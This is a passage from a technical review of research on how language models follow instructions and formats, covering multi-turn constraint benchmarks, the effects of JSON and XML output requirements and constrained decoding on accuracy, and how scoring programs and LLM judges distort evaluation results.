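Dong and colleagues first tried to predict which prompts a model would fail, since a system could then reword those in advance. For each of two models, they used 1,200 prompts, half of which the model had followed. They scored each prediction method by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

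| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model how confident it is | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Measure how predictable the prompt is to the model | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Read the model's internal state | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The third method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations after it reads the prompt but before it starts to answer. The classifier is somewhat informative, but it may have learned only that certain constraints, such as writing in capitals, are hard. To predict which wording will fail, it would have to distinguish between versions of the same item. The researchers also reported results from the layer that worked best on the test prompts, which makes the classifier look slightly better than it is.

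Next, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,623 other cousin prompts, paired with responses from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the check. Its all-ten score rose from 34.8% to over 45%. A training method that also shows the model worse responses to avoid did no better. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, lowered the score slightly. The gain from cousin prompts may be smaller on unfamiliar requests, because the training prompts came from the same IFEval items as the test and the researchers removed only exact duplicates of test prompts.

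More reasoning usually raised scores. Of the four models tested at different levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini improved the most, while Qwen3-32B got worse. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score of the open-weight models even though it did not use reasoning.

The largest gains came from generating several responses and using a program to pick one that met the constraints. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. The gains levelled off at about 12 responses.

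Extra attempts are so effective because one success per prompt is enough. If each response has an independent 80% chance of passing, a model has an 11% chance of passing all ten prompts with one attempt per prompt and a 92% chance with three. But these experiments assume that the system can recognize a correct response. The researchers suggest that a language model could extract the constraints from a user's request and a program could check them. Mistakes in the extraction would reduce the benefit, and the method helps little with qualities that a program cannot check, such as whether a post is interesting.

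### Conversations with changing constraints

Real users often add or change requirements during a conversation. A user might ask for a blog post, then forbid commas, switch to a poem, and later return to the post with a new word limit. In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) built EvolIF, a benchmark that simulates this behavior. It uses the 541 topics from IFEval and 12 groups of constraints. A program checks nine of the groups, and an LLM judge scores the other three.

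At each turn, a program selects whether to continue the topic, start a new one or return to an old one, and which constraints to add, change or remove. A language model turns these selections into a message in the style of a particular user. Automatic checks then confirm that the message conveys the right topic and constraints. The conversation ends when the model being tested fails three turns in a row, which represents a user running out of patience. Each success resets the count of failures to zero.

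The researchers ran 150 conversations with each of ten models. The next table shows the two best models, the best open-weight model and the lowest-scoring one.

| Model | Turns per conversation | Fully successful turns | Success over all turns | Stability score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 72.9% | 66.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 69.7% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
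| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 61.0% | 54.5% | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 49.7% | 38.6% | 15.8% |

The stability score is the share of turns in a conversation that meet every constraint, averaged over all conversations. GPT-5's score of 66.4% is lower than its success rate over all turns because short conversations, which tend to have a higher share of failures, count as much as long ones. Recovery measures how often a success follows a failure.

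GPT-5's failures tended to come in runs. If each turn had an independent 73% chance of success, three failures in a row would take about 68 turns on average, but GPT-5's conversations lasted only 19. Jia and colleagues take the low recovery rates as evidence that models are poor at correcting themselves. But the rule for ending a conversation automatically lowers these rates, because a conversation that ends in three failures must include at least two failed recoveries. A constraint also usually carries over to the next turn, so a model that cannot satisfy it will keep failing even if it remembers the whole conversation.

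The stability score understates how much better the best models are, because they stay in the conversation longer and face more accumulated constraints, while weaker models drop out before reaching those turns. The number of successful turns shows the difference better. GPT-5 had 3.6 times as many successful turns as Mistral Large 3, but its stability score was only 1.7 times as high.

EvolIF has no version that puts the final set of constraints into a single message, so readers cannot tell how many failures come from following a long conversation and how many from having to satisfy several constraints at once.

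### Requests that contradict training habits

Developers usually train models on tidy, correct and well-formatted answers. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow requests for the opposite. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, require models to go against eight common habits. One request is for advice on several aspects of a subject without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. LLM judges scored the answers, using a different model and instructions for each type of request, and agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

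The table shows scores on the English questions for five of the eight types.

| Request | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a faulty question | 60.0% | 29.6% | 51.9% |
| Write text with deliberate flaws | 83.7% | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Write code without comments | 83.7% | 80.1% | 82.9% |
| Use an unconventional format | 72.7% | 47.5% | 44.8% |
| Give a deliberately wrong answer | 75.3% | 90.3% | 30.8% |
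| All eight types | 73.7% | 67.2% | 50.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 ran in reasoning modes, but GPT-4.1 did not. Reasoning also seems to help within a model family. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% overall, and the standard version scored 40.3%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute low scores to habits learned in training, but they did not pair each unusual request with an ordinary one on the same subject, so some of the low scores may reflect hard tasks instead. Questions in which the instructions change midway are about four times as long as the average question, and correcting a faulty question requires knowledge as well as following instructions. A developer might also want a model that tends not to give false answers. The researchers do not claim that the requests are useful in practice, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test.

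The translations allow a more controlled comparison, because the same questions appear in both languages. When instructions changed midway, Claude Opus 4 met 61.1% of the requests in English and 79.6% in Chinese. Each language has only 54 such questions, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

### Steps in a different order

*RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) kept the questions the same and changed the order in which the model had to answer them. Each prompt contained between 10 and 300 general-knowledge questions from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and every question ended with an instruction on which one to answer next. In the linear prompts, this was always the next question on the page, while in the jumping prompts the model had to move ahead by a fixed number of questions, continuing the count from the top when it reached the end. With ten questions and jumps of three, the order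 is 1, 4, 7, 10, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8. The jump and the number of questions have no common factor other than 1, so each question comes up exactly once.

| Model | One question per prompt | Many, in order | Many, jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |
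| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 67.1% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 55.7% | 27.2% | 1.8% |

The published drop of "up to 72%" is in percentage points, unlike the figures for IFEval++. It compares jumping prompts with single questions, and the largest difference is 72.9 points, for the standard Qwen3-30B. Of that, 35.3 points appeared even when the questions were in order, so only the remaining 37.6 can be attributed to the jumps.

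The model had to output only a list of answers separated by commas, and an LLM judge compared each answer with the one expected in that position. A model that skips one question can therefore have all its later answers marked wrong, even if they are correct. Between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, were correct answers to a different question in the prompt. The prompts were also long, averaging 155 questions, and nearly all the correct answers to jumping prompts came within about the first 20 steps.

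The instructions made it even harder for a model to keep track of its place. They told it never to analyse the task and to output only the answers, so a model without a reasoning mode could not write down which question it was on. Letting it number its answers would show how much of the loss comes from this restriction.

Reicin (2026), in *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, later tried prompts that give the model more structure, for example by having it write out the full path before answering. These prompts raised the share of steps that models attempted from about 21% to 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%. Most of the remaining errors were therefore wrong answers rather than steps missed by stopping early. Paths that the model wrote itself worked about 17% better than correct paths supplied in the same format.

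## Required output formats

Asking for an answer in a format such as JSON lowers some models' accuracy by several points and does not affect others. Losses of 30 points or more usually have a more specific cause, such as a token limit that cuts off the answer or software that enforces a format the model handles badly. These tests change the format of the response, not the layout of the prompt.

### Parsing, schema fit and correctness

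Suppose a user gives the model the problem about the baker, who sells 48 rolls in the morning and 20 in the afternoon, and asks for JSON with a text field called "reasoning" and a whole-number field called "answer". A description of the required fields and their types is called a schema.

| Response | Parses | Fits the schema | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"reasoning": "48 + 20 = 68", "answer": 68}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
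| `{"reasoning": "48 + 20 = 78", "answer": 78}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"reasoning": "48 + 20 = 68", "total": "68"}` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `{"reasoning": "48 + 20 = 68", "answer": 68` | No | No | Yes |

A scoring program that reads only the "answer" field would pass the first response and fail the other three, although only one of those three contains an arithmetic error. A developer whose software crashes on a missing bracket needs all three columns to be "yes". A tester who wants to know whether JSON makes a model worse at arithmetic needs only the last column.

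The three outcomes can change independently. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested tool calls, which are JSON messages that request an action from another program. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format, raised the share of valid calls from Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time without constrained decoding, but about 45% of those calls had the wrong function or arguments.

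### An early report and its critics

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the possibility that required formats worsen models' answers. It compared free text with requests for JSON, XML or YAML, and with JSON mode, a provider setting for producing valid JSON. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on three reasoning tasks: school maths, joining the last letters of names, and tracking objects as people swap them. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

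The next table shows their results on the maths benchmark GSM8K. All four models are now out of date.

| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema in prompt | JSON, schema in prompt | JSON parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

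Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses. That holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points although nearly all its responses parsed. It looks doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku, because parsing errors could account for nearly all of its 63-point loss if they came from the prompts with a schema.

The order of the fields also mattered. On the last-letter task in JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning could not influence the answer.

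Kurt criticized the study in *Say What You Mean*, written in November 2024 on behalf of .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software. One of the JSON-mode prompts for the last-letter task contained the instruction to "use the tool" but named no tool, did not mention JSON and listed no fields. The free-text prompts specified how to present the answer.

Kurt also objected to the scoring, for which Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers from free text. On one set of saved responses, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored one to four points higher under constrained decoding on all three tasks.

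Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that on two of the tasks in Kurt's rerun, the "unstructured" prompts also asked for JSON. The comparison therefore could not show whether asking for JSON itself lowered scores. Castillo rewrote those prompts to ask for plain text, and Llama 3 8B still lost no more than about half a point with structured output.

GPT-4o-mini, however, did worse on the object-tracking task with an enforced schema than with free text. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.8%, and from 92.7% to 65.9% when the prompt included three worked examples. Poor prompts and parsing therefore explain much of the original finding, but probably not all of it.

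### Separating the request from constrained decoding

To measure the effects of the request and of constrained decoding separately, Lee and colleagues gave models the same task in three ways:

1. The prompt does not mention a format.
2. The prompt asks for a format.
3. The prompt is the same as in step 2, and software also enforces the format.

The change from the first to the second is the effect of the request, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of constrained decoding. The team tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents). The models did reasoning tasks (competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles) and writing tasks.

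For the six open-weight models, the format request lowered reasoning accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. The researchers accepted correct answers even when the format was invalid, so these drops are not simply counts of broken JSON. Across all their prompts, accuracy was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% with the format request and 55.7% with constrained decoding. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%.

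The researchers then compared free text with each format for every open model and reasoning task, both with and without constrained decoding. Of these 144 comparisons, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain. If formats had no effect, a 5% threshold would produce about seven significant results, split roughly evenly between losses and gains, so chance could explain the four gains but not the 72 losses. Forty of the losses were in maths and six in science, but the science test had only 198 questions, so it could easily miss a loss of a few points.

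The format request barely lowered scores, if at all, for three of the four closed models. The table shows the average change from free text, in points, across the three reasoning tasks. Constrained decoding was available only for JSON on the last two models.

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
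| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 |

GPT-5.4-nano gained from the request only on the logic puzzles, where the required fields seem to have led it to work more carefully. On maths and science, its scores fell by an average of 1.4 points.

Constrained decoding hurt the same model, GPT-5.4-nano, badly in some formats. On maths, it lost 59.4 points with enforced XML and 28.7 with enforced LaTeX, but gained 2.2 with enforced JSON. It had begun filling the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which parse and fit the schema but contain no answer. With the same XML prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4-nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on enforced JSON.

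When five models had to write in LaTeX instead of free text, an LLM judge scored their writing 4.8 to 15.7 points lower. Removing the markup before judging barely changed the scores, so the judge was not just reacting to the LaTeX commands.

### Conflicting results on constrained decoding

Verma reaches the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues and attributes the loss to constrained decoding. Verma tested three open-weight models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five random seeds.

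| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON raised two models' scores, but enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered all three. Most of the evidence against constrained decoding comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 25.3 points. The other two models lost 1.2 and 4.4 points and still scored higher than with free text.

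Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement cannot do harm under matched conditions. At each step, the software removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Let P(Y) be the probability that the model writes the correct answer Y without constraints. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step of that answer. Then:

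probability of Y with constraints = P(Y) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... )

Each Z is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer stays the same or rises. For example, if the correct next token has a probability of 60% and the forbidden tokens have a combined probability of 20%, Z is 0.8 and the correct token's probability rises to 75%.

The proof assumes that the prompt is the same, that the model has already written its reasoning, and that the format permits the correct answer. It also treats an answer in a broken format as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues accept such an answer if they can extract it. Under their scoring, blocking a token that breaks the format may remove a response that would have passed. The proof also doesn't apply if the format governs the reasoning, as it did in their tests. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the format can then raise or lower scores.

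Their experiments used eleven open-weight models. When the prompt and format were the same, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. On the last-letter task, for instance, it raised the accuracy of six Qwen models by 2.8 to 5.8 points when they converted finished reasoning into a plain-text answer. However, the constraints ruled out some invalid answers, so part of the gain came from extra information about what the answer could be.

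The average effect of −1.6 points is therefore a poor guide for a developer choosing one model. Enforcing a format can be harmless or helpful when it applies only to the final answer, but it can be very harmful for particular combinations of model and format.

### Can spare capacity explain the differences?

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, proposes that a format harms performance only when a model has little capacity beyond what the task requires. To test this, Fan gave four models 100 hard competition maths problems. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and asked for the answer, the known values, the approach, checked steps and other details. A "detailed prose" prompt asked for the same content without a format, which helps separate the effect of JSON from that of longer instructions.

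| Model | Short free-text prompt | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

Sonnet scored about 89% in every condition, while Haiku's accuracy fell 36.2 points when it answered in JSON. Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which 49% of its JSON responses reached. With a limit of 8,192, its JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below free text. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points without reaching the limit, so truncation cannot explain its loss.

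Sonnet's stability is also less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the test with the long JSON schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, so the drop could also reflect sensitivity to format.

Haiku appears in both studies, and its results agree when the conditions are similar. Differences in schema length and token limit explain most of the apparent conflict. Lee and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and used a schema with two fields, reasoning and answer. Asking for JSON raised Haiku's maths score by 1.1 points. In a separate comparison by Fan, Haiku scored 86.0% with free text, 90.3% with a short schema and 55.3% with the long one.

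The spare-capacity explanation does fit some of the other evidence. Requesting JSON raised Qwen3-8B's score by 4 points on Verma's school maths problems but lowered it by 9 on Lee and colleagues' competition problems. JSON also changed the scores of Fan's four models by at most 4 points on school maths. Format requirements seem to lower scores more on harder tasks.

But if free-text accuracy measures spare capacity, the theory makes several wrong predictions. Sonnet and Haiku had almost the same free-text accuracy, yet the long schema affected them very differently. In Lee and colleagues' maths test, the open-weight Olmo 3 7B scored 90.5% with free text, close to Haiku's 91.8%, but its score fell 6.3 points when it was asked for JSON. On another set of competition problems, Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Fan's rule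 of thumb is that formats are safe when a model scores above 90%.

Fan also suggests measuring capacity by how many tokens a model needs. On problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. This helps predict which model will reach a token limit, but GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and still lost 28 points.

Training probably matters as well. GPT-5.4-nano handled enforced JSON well but enforced XML very badly on the same maths problems. Its maths ability was the same in both cases, so unfamiliarity with enforced XML is a more natural explanation than a general lack of capacity. Training could also explain why recent closed models cope better with format requests, but their developers have not published enough detail for outsiders to check.

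### Answering first and formatting afterwards

A schema can prevent a model from reasoning. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 56.3% with free text but only 17.0% when the JSON allowed only the answer. Adding one field for reasoning raised the score to 58.7%. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool call, because it made the call without writing any reasoning first.

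A more general remedy is to let the model answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format. Lee and colleagues did this with two calls to the model. Compared with answering directly in the required format, this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Fan used a single prompt with a thinking phase and a formatting phase. With the long schema, this raised Haiku from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini from 37.4% to 56.7%, recovering most of the gap to their free-text scores of 89.0% and 59.6%.

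Several models scored higher with two calls than with free text, so some of the gain must have another source. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 7 points higher on the science questions. Changing the format cannot add knowledge, but a second call may let the model finish an incomplete answer or state it more clearly. Testing free text with a second call would show how much this contributes.

Reasoning modes had a similar effect. With reasoning on in both conditions, formats changed the open models' average scores on the three tasks by between −3 and +8 points. The effect did not extend to writing. Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when writing in LaTeX without reasoning and 8.4 points with it. Writing freely and converting the text afterwards reduced the loss to 0.5 points.

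Using two calls roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the software starts enforcing the format.

### Rewording a strict format request

A model can keep giving the same answer to a reworded request but stop following the required JSON format. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, published in September 2026, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open-weight models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. Each response had to be a JSON object with the category, a supporting quotation of five to ten words, and a list of three shorter phrases copied from the item. The researchers wrote the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times.

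| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B, valid JSON | Qwen2.5-7B, field rules met | Llama 3 8B, valid JSON | Llama 3 8B, field rules met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 50.3% | 94.7% | 51.0% |
| Paraphrase 1 | 31.2% | 0.7% | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Paraphrase 2 | 97.9% | 58.0% | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Paraphrase 3 | 30.9% | 8.1% | 96.0% | 44.7% |

Qwen chose the same category as it did with the original instructions at least 94% of the time, so it could still do the task. Chance cannot explain the broken JSON, because with the original instructions Qwen produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the items. Five of the other models produced valid JSON at least 84% of the time with every wording.

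The paraphrases were not fully equivalent, however. The original and paraphrase 2 call the three phrases a "list", but paraphrases 1 and 3 leave that word out. Qwen failed on exactly those two versions, and in the published example it wrote the phrases without the square brackets that JSON requires for a list. The response is still invalid, but the instructions had lost a useful detail. The missing word does not explain Llama's results, since Llama failed on paraphrase 2 and did well on paraphrase 3. The limit of 150 tokens per response may also have cut off some objects before the closing bracket.

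The scoring also left out the rule against any text outside the JSON. No model obeyed this rule in more than about 15% of its responses with any wording, but the "field rules met" columns are often much higher, so they must include responses with extra text around the object. Constrained decoding could have prevented both the extra text and the missing brackets, but a standard schema would not have ensured that the model copied its quotations accurately.

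### Scoring Markdown

Markdown, which uses plain characters to mark headings, lists and tables, is harder to score than JSON because a document can be valid and still badly organized. *FMBench* (Wang, Zhou and Ding, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,100 documents for this problem, 300 of them for testing. The model has to arrange a text according to a detailed layout without changing the text's content or order. One score measures whether the output's meaning matches a reference document, and another is supposed to measure its structure.

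To produce the structure score, a language model summarizes the response and the reference, and a program compares the meaning of the two summaries. The score does not check the Markdown itself, so a response with a broken table could score well if its summary is similar to the reference's. The scores also barely distinguish the models, since all four models tested, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.95 and 0.98 before and after training.

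Wang and colleagues report a trade-off between meaning and structure, but their figures barely support it. In the clearest case, a second stage of training lowered one model's meaning score from 0.9601 to 0.9482 and raised its structure score from 0.9602 to 0.9603. They acknowledge that the measure can miss small formatting errors and suggest adding programs that check the nesting of lists and the number of columns in tables.

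## Scoring errors and chance variation

A model can answer every wording of a prompt correctly and still get erratic scores if the scoring program misreads some of its answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, but hardly changed when an LLM judged the model's written answers. Chance variation can also be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. A model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs, and if a test runs each prompt only once, that difference will look like an effect of the wording.

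### Correct answers that fail

Suppose a model solves the problem about the baker, who sells 48 rolls in the morning and 20 in the afternoon. The scoring program takes the last number in the response as the answer and compares it with the correct total, 68.

| Response | Number the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is 68. | 68 | Pass |
| 68 rolls: 48 in the morning and 20 in the afternoon. | 20 | Fail |
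| Sixty-eight rolls. | None | Fail |

The last two are false failures, correct answers that the scorer marks wrong. Number formats also cause them. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scoring program for a multilingual maths test that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, "1.000" means one thousand, but this program would read it as 1.

False failures distort a perturbation test most when the perturbation changes how the model phrases its answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of items right with both the clean and the reworded prompts. If the scoring program marks 5% of the correct answers wrong in both cases, both scores are 85.5% and there is no drop. If it marks 5% wrong with the clean prompts and 20% wrong with the reworded ones, the score drops 13.5 points, from 85.5% to 72%, even though the model's accuracy did not change.

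Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured such errors for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, scored the responses with fixed rules, and compared the results with labels from another language model. Human checkers agreed with 97.5% of the 3,212 labels they reviewed. The table shows how many points the fixed rules changed some models' accuracy by. A parsing error means the program could not find the answer, and a matching error means it found the answer but compared it wrongly with the correct one.

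| Model and task | Total | Parsing | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, maths | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

On multiple-choice tasks, these errors lowered Qwen3 32B by about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. Many of the matching errors came from answers that followed the required format but included more words than the reference answer. Some responses that the program could not parse were also wrong. It failed to parse more than 60% of Llama 3 70B's maths responses, and fewer than half of those were correct.

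This shows how much can depend on the style of an answer, although none of it involved perturbed prompts. On Brittlebench's multiple-choice questions, Romanou and colleagues score only the option inside a special answer tag. If a perturbation leads a model to omit the tag, the model's score falls even when it names the right option.

### Twelve templates and two ways of scoring

Hua and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, using greedy decoding. They used GPT-4o to help produce 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers), and the requested wording of the answer.

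The researchers first scored the open-weight models' multiple-choice answers by likelihood, a common method that does not require a written response. The program checks how probable the model finds each option as the next text after the prompt, and takes the most probable option as the answer. This works well if the model is about to name an option. But one template asks for an answer of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the natural first word is "I". All the options may then be improbable as the next text, and the most probable one may not be the one the model would have chosen in a written response. This could explain why Gemma-2-9B scored 90% with one template but 25% with another, which is no better than guessing among four options.

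Each model then wrote a response. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, the science benchmark, the standard deviation of Gemma's accuracy across templates was 28 points with likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

The rankings of the models also became steadier. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from any two templates.

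| Benchmark | Four open models, likelihood | Same four models, judge | All seven models, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column is not very informative about models of similar ability. If the three commercial models always took the top three places in the same order and the order of the other four were completely random, the average correlation for all seven would still be 0.82. On GPQA, the ranking of the four open models changed considerably even with the judge. These models probably guess at many of its very hard questions, and models with similar scores easily change places.

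On open-ended questions, a program can score as reliably as a judge if its rules suit the task. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the program counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the reference answer was "50 years". Switching to the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. On the maths benchmark MATH, the program simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct one. The correlation was 0.96 with either scorer.

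Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had less success with fixed rules on MATH, where the rules matched their labels on only 73.3% of answers. The difference may be due to worked examples, which show a model how to mark its final answer. Of the two studies, only *Flaw or Artifact?* included them in its MATH prompts.

#### Answers that changed while the average did not

To check the judge's work, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked in all 12 templates. The 12 answers were either all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions overall, and on 86% in ARC-Challenge but only 52% in GPQA. The remaining questions had a mix of right and wrong answers, even though average accuracy was stable.

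Requiring 12 identical results is strict, so it is also useful to compare templates two at a time. The students' results imply that two randomly chosen templates gave different results on 5% to 9% of questions overall and on 8% to 16% of GPQA questions. This share equals the PromptSensiScore, and Zhuo and colleagues treat scores below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, like the 7.5% of results that flipped when Hu and colleagues repeated identical prompts.

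The students' verdicts closely matched the judge's on most benchmarks. They matched least closely on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed most with one another, so the improvement there is less certain than on the other benchmarks.

#### How far the finding reaches

*Flaw or Artifact?* gives good evidence that likelihood scoring and crude matching can greatly exaggerate the effect of a template. This also happens with older models such as Llama 2 7B, where changing the scorer reduced the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8.

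Sclar and colleagues also used likelihood scoring in their 2023 study of prompt layouts, and this may have caused some of the large spreads they found. Their prompts contained worked examples, which show the model where the option belongs, so the problem was probably smaller than in the tests by Hua and colleagues.

Hua and colleagues varied templates but did not add typos to the questions. A typo that hides a fact the model needs can make its answer wrong under any scoring method, so their results cannot show that the losses from typos are mostly scoring errors.

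### Judges are sensitive to prompts too

An LLM judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, published in October 2026, tested five judge models on 12 datasets, with five wordings of each set of instructions. The table shows how well the scores agreed, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

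| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same judge prompt, five runs, temperature near zero | 0.89 |
| Same judge prompt, five runs, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Five wordings, temperature near zero | 0.40 |
| People given reworded instructions | 0.80 |

The third figure is the average from the paper's main table, but its text gives 0.24. Either way, rewording affected the judges much more than it affected people. The second row, which is just as important for a tester, shows that repeating an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7 produced about as much disagreement as rewording did at a temperature near zero.

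Judges were more consistent when they compared an answer with a reference (0.47) than when they rated the overall quality of a conversation (0.26). For comparisons with a reference, the figure ranged from 0.20 for one judge model to 0.85 for another. These judges gave scores from 1 to 5, so a change from 4 to 5 counted as a disagreement. *Flaw or Artifact?* uses a judge that only has to decide whether two answers match. Such judges have less room to vary, but the newer paper did not test them.

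Hua and colleagues tried a different judge model, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge and got almost the same rank correlation (0.96 instead of 0.95). The results were similar except for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers.

Consistent verdicts don't guarantee a consistent ranking. The frequent ranking changes in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* came from the correctness judge for the reading benchmark SQuAD v2, whose verdicts were among the most consistent. The models' scores may have been so close that a few changed verdicts were enough to reorder them.

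Averaging a judge's scores over the five wordings brought them closer to human judgments. On three datasets, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42–0.49 with the default wording to about 0.55. The paper did not compare this with averaging five runs of one wording, so some of the gain may come from judging each answer five times.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues avoid the problem by training a small classifier to compare answers, which needs no written instructions. Its results matched their labels on 93.7% of MATH answers and on 88% to 91% of answers about a passage. But the training labels came from an LLM judge, so the classifier may repeat that judge's mistakes.

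### When strict scoring is right

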